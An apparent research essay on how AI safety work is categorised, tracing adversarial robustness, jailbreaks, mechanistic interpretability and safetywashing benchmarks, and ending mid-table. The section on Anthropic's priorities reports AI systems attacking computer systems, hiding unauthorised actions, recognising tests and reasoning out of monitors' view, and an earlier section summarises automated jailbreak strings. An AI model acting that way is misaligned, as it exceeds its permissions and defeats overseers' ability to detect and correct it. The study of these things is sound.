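Security researchers could claim to have studied adversarial machine learning first. Biggio and Roli (2017) subtitled their survey *Wild Patterns* "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", which puts the start of the field well before the images misclassified as ostriches. They began with work on the security of older learning algorithms, connected it to newer research on deep networks, and pointed out common misconceptions about how to evaluate the security of machine learning.

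Safety researchers gradually made adversarial robustness part of their field. The 2016 agenda mentioned attacks on machine learning only as a related problem. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers included adversarial inputs under robustness, one of three areas in their plan for building safe AI, according to Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). By 2021, robustness was one of the four main problems in the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues.

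Many machine learning researchers kept studying adversarial examples for what they reveal about networks. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several rival explanations, including excessive linearity and "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a network predict labels but make no sense to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) complicates the second explanation, because averaging the changes that fooled several networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. The paper describes the practical harm as a loss of reliability, the same word that Silva and Oduro use for their separate class.

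### The 2018 dispute over realistic attackers

By 2018, dozens of papers proposed defences against adversarial examples, and many gave security as the reason. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined whether the attackers in these papers resembled real ones. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image $x$ with true label $y$, and may add any change $\delta$ that stays below a size limit $\epsilon$:

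$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; L(x + \delta, y)$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. Most papers then reported how often the classifier still got $x + \delta_{adv}$ right. This became the usual measure of adversarial robustness, but it is unreliable because a weak search for $\delta_{adv}$ makes a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers later showed that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported.

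Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch. The most common example in the literature was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise, but a vandal can knock the sign over instead. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car already has to cope with missing ones.

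Success under the standard rules was also weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. The best defence for handwritten digits failed every time when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, without trying to make the change subtle. Drawing a randomly placed line across the digit caused an error after a median of six tries. Many defences also increased errors on ordinary images, which they counted as a loss of security because an attacker can submit unaltered images until one is misclassified.

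Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on both of the early papers, co-authored this one and recorded his disagreement in it. He argued that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. In his view, researchers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. For one defended model, trading accuracy for robustness was worthwhile only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic research that might help security later.

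The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper used the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 that seemed not to have happened. The road-safety argument persisted anyway, and the 2023 paper on human-identifiable features still warns that a misreading could trigger sudden acceleration and perhaps an accident.

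This dispute affects whether defence papers should be labelled as safety work, because many of them claimed a benefit that their experiments couldn't establish. A classifier that resists invisible changes to an image may advance the study of learning, but someone has to name a system it would make safer before it can be called a safety advance.

### The move to chat models

Chat models face realistic attackers, because developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and some users try to get around the refusals. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings of text they had found automatically with open models also made commercial chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. This was the same transfer effect reported for image classifiers in 2013, but it could now produce dangerous instructions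 rather than an image mislabelled as an ostrich.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned that the field was about to repeat the faulty evaluations of defences for image classifiers, and that companies might deploy defences that didn't work. It proposed a first set of requirements for testing defences on language models.

The meaning of "robustness" changed as research moved from image classifiers to language models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) defines a language model's robustness as its ability to "stay aligned & safe despite adversarial inputs", which makes any paper on robustness a safety paper. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) goes further and calls the topic "adversarial alignment". In a single comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a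 post about a database of safety papers, a reader suggested splitting the database's "Adversarial Robustness" category into several kinds of jailbreak, which would leave no place for image classifiers.

OpenAI's structure now reflects the new meaning too. Arb Research lists robustness as a team within the company's Safety Systems group. Arb's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a paper on adversarial robustness among OpenAI's safety work. The first author of that paper is Wojciech Zaremba, who was the second author of the 2013 paper.

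The objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised largely doesn't apply to chat models. Attackers exist, they can type whatever they like, and they don't need to hide the change from a human observer. But the problem is less precisely defined than it was for images, where each image has a true label and anyone can measure how much its pixels have changed. For a chatbot, researchers have to decide which answers count as harmful and what the attacker may do.

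*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, argues that the shift to language models has made matters worse. It says progress was slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to an input, and that the language-model problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* attributes part of the difficulty to testing, where bias and noise enter at several stages and computing costs are high. The safety label now fits the topic better than it did in 2018, but claims to have made models safer are harder to check.

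### A rule based on the type of model

Silva and Oduro needed a rule that a classifier could apply to tens of thousands of abstracts, so they count adversarial robustness as reliability research for narrow vision models and as safety research for language models and agents. This fits their narrow definition of safety, which includes misuse. Fooling an image classifier usually produces a wrong label, while jailbreaking a language model may get someone help with a crime, and a hijacked agent can act on its own.

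The type of model is only a rough guide to the harm, though. Many chat models accept pictures. Labelling by model type would make a small change to a picture a reliability problem for an image classifier and a safety problem for a chat model, even if the mathematics were identical. The safety label makes sense when the altered picture leads the chat model to give dangerous advice, but less sense when the model only mistakes a dog for an ostrich.

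Other narrow systems are harder to place because the rule mentions only vision models. When one of the authors reviewed disagreements between the two classifying models, the papers that the first pass had wrongly kept included some on the security of narrow models, so in practice the exclusion extends beyond vision. Yet one of the attacks that Gilmer and colleagues took seriously was a hidden voice command that makes a home assistant unlock a security system. Some narrow classifiers also protect a larger model, for example by screening requests before they reach a chatbot. An attack on such a filter could allow the misuse that the narrow definition covers.

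Not all robustness research on language models is about attackers. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) also covers noisy input and text unlike the training data, and recommends testing these together with adversarial prompts. A chatbot that misreads a customer's typing errors has what would ordinarily be called a reliability problem. Silva and Oduro's rule mentions only adversarial robustness, so it doesn't classify a paper on typing errors as safety research. But a study that combined all three conditions would have to go into a single class.

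In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples and also found that single units in a network were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Oddly, Silva and Oduro's rules would count the finding about units as safety research on subject alone, because it is interpretability, but not the adversarial examples that made the paper famous.

### Two accounts of 2020

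The two narrow counts differ on which safety topic was largest in the early years. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, adversarial robustness was the largest subtopic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's count for 2020, 56 per cent of safety papers were about understanding models, and 18 per cent were about attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations combined.

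One possible explanation is that the AI Safety Research Tracker counts attacks on image classifiers as safety and Silva and Oduro don't, but the Tracker's write-up doesn't specify how it treats these attacks. The write-up names the four classes, and the detailed rules are in the classification prompt released with the code.

The Tracker probably excluded most of this work on vision robustness as well. It counted only 105 safety papers, on all subjects, among the 13,341 papers accepted at its three conferences from 2020 to 2022. Toner and Acharya found 4,406 papers in a single group devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples. Their count was not limited to those conferences, but a topic that large probably accounted for more than 105 papers there, even without interpretability and other safety subjects. The Tracker's classifier may have excluded the papers because of a written rule or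 because of how it interpreted their abstracts.

The disagreement is therefore probably due to a few borderline papers. Silva and Oduro warn that their 2020 shares are unstable because there were so few papers. Their largest group, at 56 per cent, contains 19 papers, and robustness, at 18 per cent, contains about six, so another 14 papers on attacks would have made robustness the largest. The second pass may have removed some papers of this kind. The Tracker also scored how central safety was to each paper, but its published total appears to include papers with any score. The two studies also covered different conferences and used different subtopic lists, so the second pass may explain only part of the gap.

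Neither result is good evidence about what most safety researchers were doing in 2020. Someone could settle the narrower disagreement by comparing the two lists for that year paper by paper, which would take an afternoon once both sets of labels are public.

### How the Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose its keywords

Toner and Acharya had met the same boundary problem earlier, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They wanted to find safety research on a map that groups papers into clusters by their citations. They collected terms from three documents about AI safety and left out any that were too broad for a search. Their robustness list had ten entries:

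- adversarial learning
- adversarial example
- machine learning security
- safe exploration
- safety margin
- error correction
- graceful degradation
- failsafe, in three spellings

They left out "distributional shift" because people use the term across many areas of machine learning, although DeepMind's description of robustness names it alongside adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Roytburg and Miller later included the term, which may be one reason Silva and Oduro moved so many of their safety papers to general machine learning.

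Toner and Acharya used the keywords only as a first filter, selecting 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read titles and samples of abstracts, and discarded clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction, which had presumably matched the keyword "error correction". Because the clusters were based on citations, a paper could enter the final set without containing any keyword. Research on distributional shift could therefore be included if it belonged to a cluster selected through another keyword, but if researchers on the subject formed a separate community, their work might have been missed.

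Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three were about robustness:

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |

The 2013 and 2014 papers were the two most cited in these clusters. The first cluster alone contained 29 per cent of all the papers that Toner and Acharya linked to safety. Reclassifying it as reliability research, as Silva and Oduro's rule would largely require, would cut the estimated size of the field by more than a quarter. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems.

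CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now counts AI safety research with a trained classifier. Its definition, in *How we define AI safety*, covers cases where real-world data differ from the training data, so the count includes work described by the term that was too common to search for.

### Should the older work be relabelled as safety?

The older research already counts as safety under the broad definition, so the dispute is about the narrow one. The best case for relabelling is that transfer between models, the arms race between attacks and defences, and the danger of weak evaluations all appeared in work on images before work on chatbots, and some of the same people did both. If safety histories begin with jailbreaks, the researchers who learned these lessons lose credit, and newcomers may have to learn them again. The 2023 warning about faulty evaluations shows that this was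 a real concern.

But much of the older work fails the other tests for a safety label. Its founders wanted to understand and improve learning. Many later papers did claim a security benefit, but Gilmer and colleagues found that these papers' assumptions matched few real threats. The defences also tended to work only against the kind of change they were built for. A funder who counted thousands of such papers as research on misuse or loss of control could conclude that the field had covered those dangers well, when most of the effort went into classifying small images correctly.

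Influence on later safety work isn't enough to justify the label either. If it were, research on spam filters would also count, since researchers in that area were studying determined attackers before anyone altered an image to fool a deep network. Citations are a better way to credit influence, because a safety paper can cite the vision and security research it builds on without anyone reclassifying that research.

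Some older papers still have a good claim to count as safety work, such as studies of attacks on systems whose failure could do serious harm. Gilmer and colleagues' requirement that security papers describe at least one real system and a plausible attacker works better for these than a rule about model type. Goodfellow's defence of basic research is a fair objection, because such a test would exclude work whose use becomes clear only later. The objection is weaker for a count of safety papers than for a funding decision, because a count can be revised.

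## Mechanistic interpretability and earlier work on language models

Interpretability is the largest safety topic in both narrow counts, and researchers now call much of it "mechanistic interpretability". When that term appeared in 2020, researchers in natural language processing had already been studying the internals of language models for several years. Some of them complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent their methods and overlook their papers. Whether they are right depends partly on what the term covers, which people also dispute.

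### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. Papers that fit one meaning often don't fit another.

- Narrow technical: the research explains a model's behaviour through causal mechanisms in its intermediate representations. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads fits. These are parts of a language model that, given "ABABA", look for an earlier "A", find what followed it and predict "B". Clark and colleagues' 2019 study of the language model BERT fails, because it showed only a correlation between the model's attention and syntax.
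- Broad technical: the research describes anything inside a model, such as its activations or weights. The BERT study fits. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2020 work on behavioural testing fails, because it compares inputs with outputs and never looks inside.
- Narrow cultural: the research comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, which has close ties to AI safety. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, fit. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fail, although they had used a similar method a year earlier.
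- Broad cultural: the research is about interpretability of any kind. Simonyan and colleagues' 2014 paper on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier, fits. Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, fails because it proposes a network and doesn't try to explain one.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think induction heads, the standard example of mechanistic work, fall short of this because one would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "A" to the answer "B". But Neel Nanda, who now leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit in *A Comprehensive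 Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes the research community a paper's authors belong to, not the methods they used. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment. They assign it to the older community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language processing.

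### Two communities

Chris Olah, one of two lead authors on the 2016 safety agenda, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts about image classifiers that he and others at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. At the time, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, and other researchers had begun to doubt that the maps explained much. Olah's group wanted to work out from a network's weights how its neurons carry out a computation, such as detecting a curve. Olah has since confirmed that he chose the name to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

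The distinction was useful in vision, but language researchers had never relied mainly on saliency maps. Since about 2016 they had trained probes on hidden states, traced attention, and looked for individual neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track in the main programme. Many machine learning researchers saw little of this work because they treated language as an application and vision as the core of the field. Saphra found that ICML 2020 papers citing the leading vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one.

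The two lines of work began to overlap in 2021, when researchers from the OpenAI project, by then at Anthropic, started studying language models. They described their aim as reverse engineering the models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Many of the people who joined came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums and in chat groups, where few language researchers saw the work.

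Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they describe, as both had published on the interpretability of language models before most of the newcomers arrived. They also consulted the other side, and thank Nanda and Olah for comments. Their central claim is that mechanistic interpretability was new in vision but directly continued an existing field once it moved to language. Two methods allow a closer check of that claim.

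### Activation patching

Activation patching shows which parts of a network are responsible for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input while replacing one component's activation with the stored value. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. A probe can't establish that the network uses the information it detects, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

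Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted a method from causal inference that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. For example, a drug can affect a patient directly, but it can also cause a headache for which the patient takes aspirin, which has effects of its own. Vig and colleagues treated a language model's neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, and asked how much gender bias passes through each one.

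In their worked example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. The measure of bias, $y$, is the first number divided by the second, or 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", $y$ rises to 13.1, so the total effect of the change is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To find the share that flows through a component $z$, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and gave $z$ the value it takes when the prompt contains "man":

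$\text{indirect effect} = \dfrac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$

They averaged this over many prompts. They also patched attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Negation reverses entailment, so "dance" entails "move" but "not move" entails "not dance". A short program can handle such cases by storing the relation between the two words in a variable and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for a place where BERT stores that variable. At one promising location, they swapped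 the activations between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps, and checked whether BERT's answer changed exactly when the program's answer would.

Geiger and colleagues found four groups of examples in which it always did. The largest had 98 members, and a group larger than 20 would almost never arise by chance. But 98 examples are less than 4 per cent of the dataset, and the researchers concluded only that BERT partly implements the algorithm. They also wrote that the method still lacked a formal foundation.

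The paper that later received the credit is Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, known as the ROME paper after the editing method it introduced. Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. They used three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and they record every activation.
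2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in a larger GPT-2. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came through the feed-forward modules, which process each word position separately, rather than through attention.

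Meng and colleagues then tested this by editing the model. They treated one feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$, and calculated a small change that stores a new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible:

$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, $k_*$ represents the Space Needle, and $v_*$ represents a new location, such as Paris. On a standard test, the method stored the edited fact in 99.8 per cent of cases, and ordinary fine-tuning did so in 99.6 per cent. The harder part was getting the model to apply the new fact to rephrased questions without changing unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues reported that only their method did both on a more difficult set of invented facts.

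All three papers use patching, but for different questions. Vig and colleagues measured how much of a bias passes through each component of a model, Geiger and colleagues compared a network with a program, and Meng and colleagues located facts in a model and rewrote them. Patching was two years old when Meng and colleagues used it in 2022, but their results about facts and the link to editing were new.

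Meng and colleagues didn't claim to have invented activation patching in the ROME paper. They described their tracing as causal mediation analysis and cited Vig and colleagues for applying it. The two papers share an author, Yonatan Belinkov. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda mistakenly credited the technique to the ROME paper in his 2022 guide, but he classed only the technique, not the paper, as mechanistic interpretability. He therefore wasn't claiming the invention for his own community. Still, popular guides to the field tend to start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them would probably miss the 2020 papers.

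The 2020 work by Vig and colleagues had its own precursors. They cited a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to alter a language model's hidden states, and they took their definitions of direct and indirect effects from 2001 work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change what it writes, without changing its weights. Subramani and colleagues first asked whether such a vector could make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. For a sentence $x$, they searched for the vector $z$ that makes each of its words most probable given the words before it:

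$\hat{z} = \underset{z}{\arg\max} \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$

Adding the vector in a middle layer made the model reproduce the sentence almost perfectly, with a score above 99 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping word sequences. The best vector added just before the output scored under 7.

They then used these vectors to change the sentiment of reviews. They averaged the vectors of 100 negative sentences, subtracted the average for 100 positive ones, and added a multiple $\lambda$ of the difference to the vector of a new sentence:

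$z_{\text{new}} = z + \lambda(\bar{z}_{\text{negative}} - \bar{z}_{\text{positive}})$

With $\lambda$ at 1, "the taste is excellent!" did not change. At 1.5 the model produced repetitive text about a bitter taste, and at 2 it produced "the taste is unpleasant". The method did about as well as some models built for the task, but others that borrowed techniques from machine translation did much better.

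Turner and colleagues skipped the optimisation search. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. This takes much less computation, since it needs only a pair of short prompts. They tested the method on sentiment and toxicity in newer models, including LLaMA-3.

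Both papers use the subtraction of opposites, which goes back at least to 2013, when word2vec made arithmetic with word vectors popular. Subramani and colleagues showed before Turner and colleagues did that it could change the tone of a language model's output. Turner and colleagues contributed a simpler method and evidence that it works on larger models. Their project started as a post, and their list of contributions credits one author, Leech, with turning the post into the main text and reviewing the literature. A project that starts as a post and reviews the literature later can gain readers before anyone has looked for earlier work.

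*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented the reading and control of a model's representations as an emerging area inspired by cognitive neuroscience. In a public post, Belinkov called the work important but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines. Subramani and colleagues had changed the tone of restaurant reviews, while Zou and colleagues looked at honesty and power-seeking. A reader who labels papers by subject could therefore reasonably count only the later paper as safety research, even though both manipulate representations.

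Sparse features are a less clear-cut case. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will be easier to name than a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's 2023 results with this method prompted a lot of follow-up work. Language researchers had been making sparse representations since at least 2018, but a shared interest in sparsity is a weaker precedent than a shared operation such as patching.

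### The complaint of reinvention, and the replies

Missing citations deny earlier researchers credit and can also lead newer ones to repeat known mistakes. Language researchers learned early that probes can mislead. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which meant that the probes were learning much of the task themselves. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and trusting it only if it did well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Geiger and colleagues used this check in 2020. A newcomer who began with papers from 2022 could easily train a lie detector without it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that recent probes and sparse autoencoders have many of the old problems, including a lack of causal evidence that the model uses what the researcher has found. Overlooking the earlier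 work becomes a safety problem if someone builds a safety monitor on such a probe.

Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, but the newcomers' work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this work excited language researchers too. The newcomers also put much more effort into solving the problem of neurons that respond to several concepts, which earlier researchers had noticed. They also brought more people into the field, which Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Despite their criticism, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

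Mechanistic interpretability researchers have answered some of the criticism. By Olah's account, the name was meant to distinguish the work from research on saliency maps, so it was not a claim to have invented the methods of language research. In his 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict technical boundary and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. This explanation is candid, but it concedes much of the critics' argument. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he also acknowledged that his community had begun publishing at general machine learning conferences rather than specialist language venues. ACL's preprint rules, since relaxed, had discouraged some of these researchers.

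Some criticism comes from inside AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is also the senior (last-listed) author of the representation engineering paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe use Belinkov's complaint about that paper to illustrate friction with the mechanistic community, even though Hendrycks is a critic of that community. Safety researchers and mechanistic interpretability researchers overlap but are not identical groups, so a complaint against one may not apply to the other.

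These cases suggest that the complaint about credit is largely justified, although the ROME paper cited its predecessors properly and still received credit for the method. The stronger claim, that the newcomers only repeated old work, is less well supported, because each later paper did something its predecessor had not.

### Why established researchers took the name

By 2024 many language researchers were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, half joking, attribute this to incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and needed supervisors, grants were available, and using the name showed that a researcher was taking part in current discussions. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, we would expect established researchers to have adopted the name without changing their methods much.

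Later publications fit that prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. But it also lists David Bau of the ROME paper and Atticus Geiger, who had both worked on the topic in academia, and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) is an even better test. The survey appeared in June 2026 in *Computational Linguistics*, a language-processing journal. Belinkov and Bau co-wrote it with Samuel Marks, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Anthropic, a leading safety-focused company. It organises the whole field by causal mediation analysis, the framework that Vig, Belinkov and others had brought to language models in 2020. The subtitle called the subject "causal interpretability"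 when the survey was first released in 2024, but "mechanistic interpretability" in the journal version. So the older community accepted the new name, and Marks co-wrote a survey built on that community's framework.

This evidence shows that the name spread, but not why. Belinkov had called in 2023 for mechanistic researchers to submit to language venues, and he may have adopted their term only so that they would find his survey. Joint projects could also have made the distinction pointless. Transformer repeats Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation about students and funders, so it adds no independent support.

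ICML hosted another mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2026, and the term's meaning has continued to broaden. Researchers now use it for linear probes and almost any other use of a model's internals. Some call the original project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability to distinguish it from this broader usage. A hypothetical paper on linear probes would not have met the narrow technical definition in 2020, but the same paper could be submitted as mechanistic interpretability today.

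### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

Google DeepMind's team was the first of the two to announce that it had moved away from full reverse engineering. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned to "pragmatic interpretability" over the previous year. They would now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a later safety goal. They said this scope "includes much non-mech interp work". Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

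Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, began with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the result hard to trust. Nanda concluded from such cases that simple steering had done better than more complex methods. Steering, one of the techniques with the clearest precedent in language research, had thus become a practical safety tool.

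Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking models into interpretable parts. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, together with basic research on how models think and generalise.

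Lindsey gives reasons based on the behaviour of recent models. Developers often check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this check may catch less in future. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have shown more promise. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence.

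Both teams still study the insides of models, and work in the older style was still appearing shortly before Anthropic's announcement. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson, who also work at Anthropic, published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a single-layer network. They examined connections that look meaningful but are irrelevant or even harmful to what the model does, and that make its weights hard to read like a program.

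### When the safety label rests on motive

Some descriptions of the field include safety in its definition. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), mechanistic work is distinguished mainly by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and its strong motivation towards safety. Kowalska (2025) surveys a wide range of methods under the name and gives safety and trust as the field's primary goal. The two company teams are still motivated by safety but have since scaled back their ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. Many academics who adopted the name were studying language models for scientific reasons before safety researchers arrived, and presumably some still are.

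This change weakens one argument for counting reverse engineering as safety research. Researchers could call a study of a toy network safety research because complete understanding might one day let people check every feature of a model for signs of deception. Nanda's glossary lists this idea as "enumerative safety" and calls it ambitious. If two of the leading teams no longer treat complete understanding as their main route to safety, a new paper on a toy network needs a more specific reason for the label. The change doesn't alter what earlier researchers were trying to do, so a label based on their motives stands. It also doesn't prove that the ambitious programme will fail, since a team that wants results within 18 months has to set aside slow research even if it would eventually prove valuable.

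Authors may keep a sentence about the dangers of opaque AI in their abstracts after their reasons for the work have changed. This could have a large effect on the counts, because more than a third of the papers that passed Silva and Oduro's motivation gate are about interpretability.

A strict motive test also gives odd results for the papers in these disputes. Vig and colleagues wanted to understand gender bias, so Silva and Oduro's rules would probably place their paper under ethics. Meng and colleagues present their work as a study of how models store facts and don't mention catastrophic risk in the abstract, so their paper might fail the test. A later paper that patched activations to study deception would pass, even though it used the same operation as the other two. Labelling by use would treat the three papers more alike.

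Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted in 2024 that AI alignment researchers might turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking some of the field's resources with them. So far, alignment researchers have turned away from one of the field's goals, and Lindsey's reasons suggest that companies need interpretability more than before. The prediction could still come true for research with no near-term use in safety. The people most likely to continue that research are those who, as Saphra and Wiegreffe put it, share a scientific curiosity about the tools they use. They may still use the word "mechanistic" in their papers long after safety has stopped motivating the work.

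## Safety benchmarks and progress in general capabilities

Interpretability work is often labelled as safety research because of its motive, which is hard for outsiders to check. A benchmark gives them more to check because it is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which researchers can compare dozens of models. If more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its safety score just by training a more capable model. Presenting that gain as progress in safety is called safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a statistical test to identify safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general capabilities in this way.

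### How the test works

Ren and colleagues first needed one number for each model's general capability. They took $m$ models and $b$ ordinary capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and entered the scores in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

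$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$

Next they arranged the scoring of each safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated

$\text{capabilities correlation} = \text{corr}_{\text{models}}(\text{capability score}, \text{safety score})$

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the models' rankings by capability and by safety. It is 100 per cent if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one reverses the other.

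All the numbers in this small example are invented:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreaks resisted |
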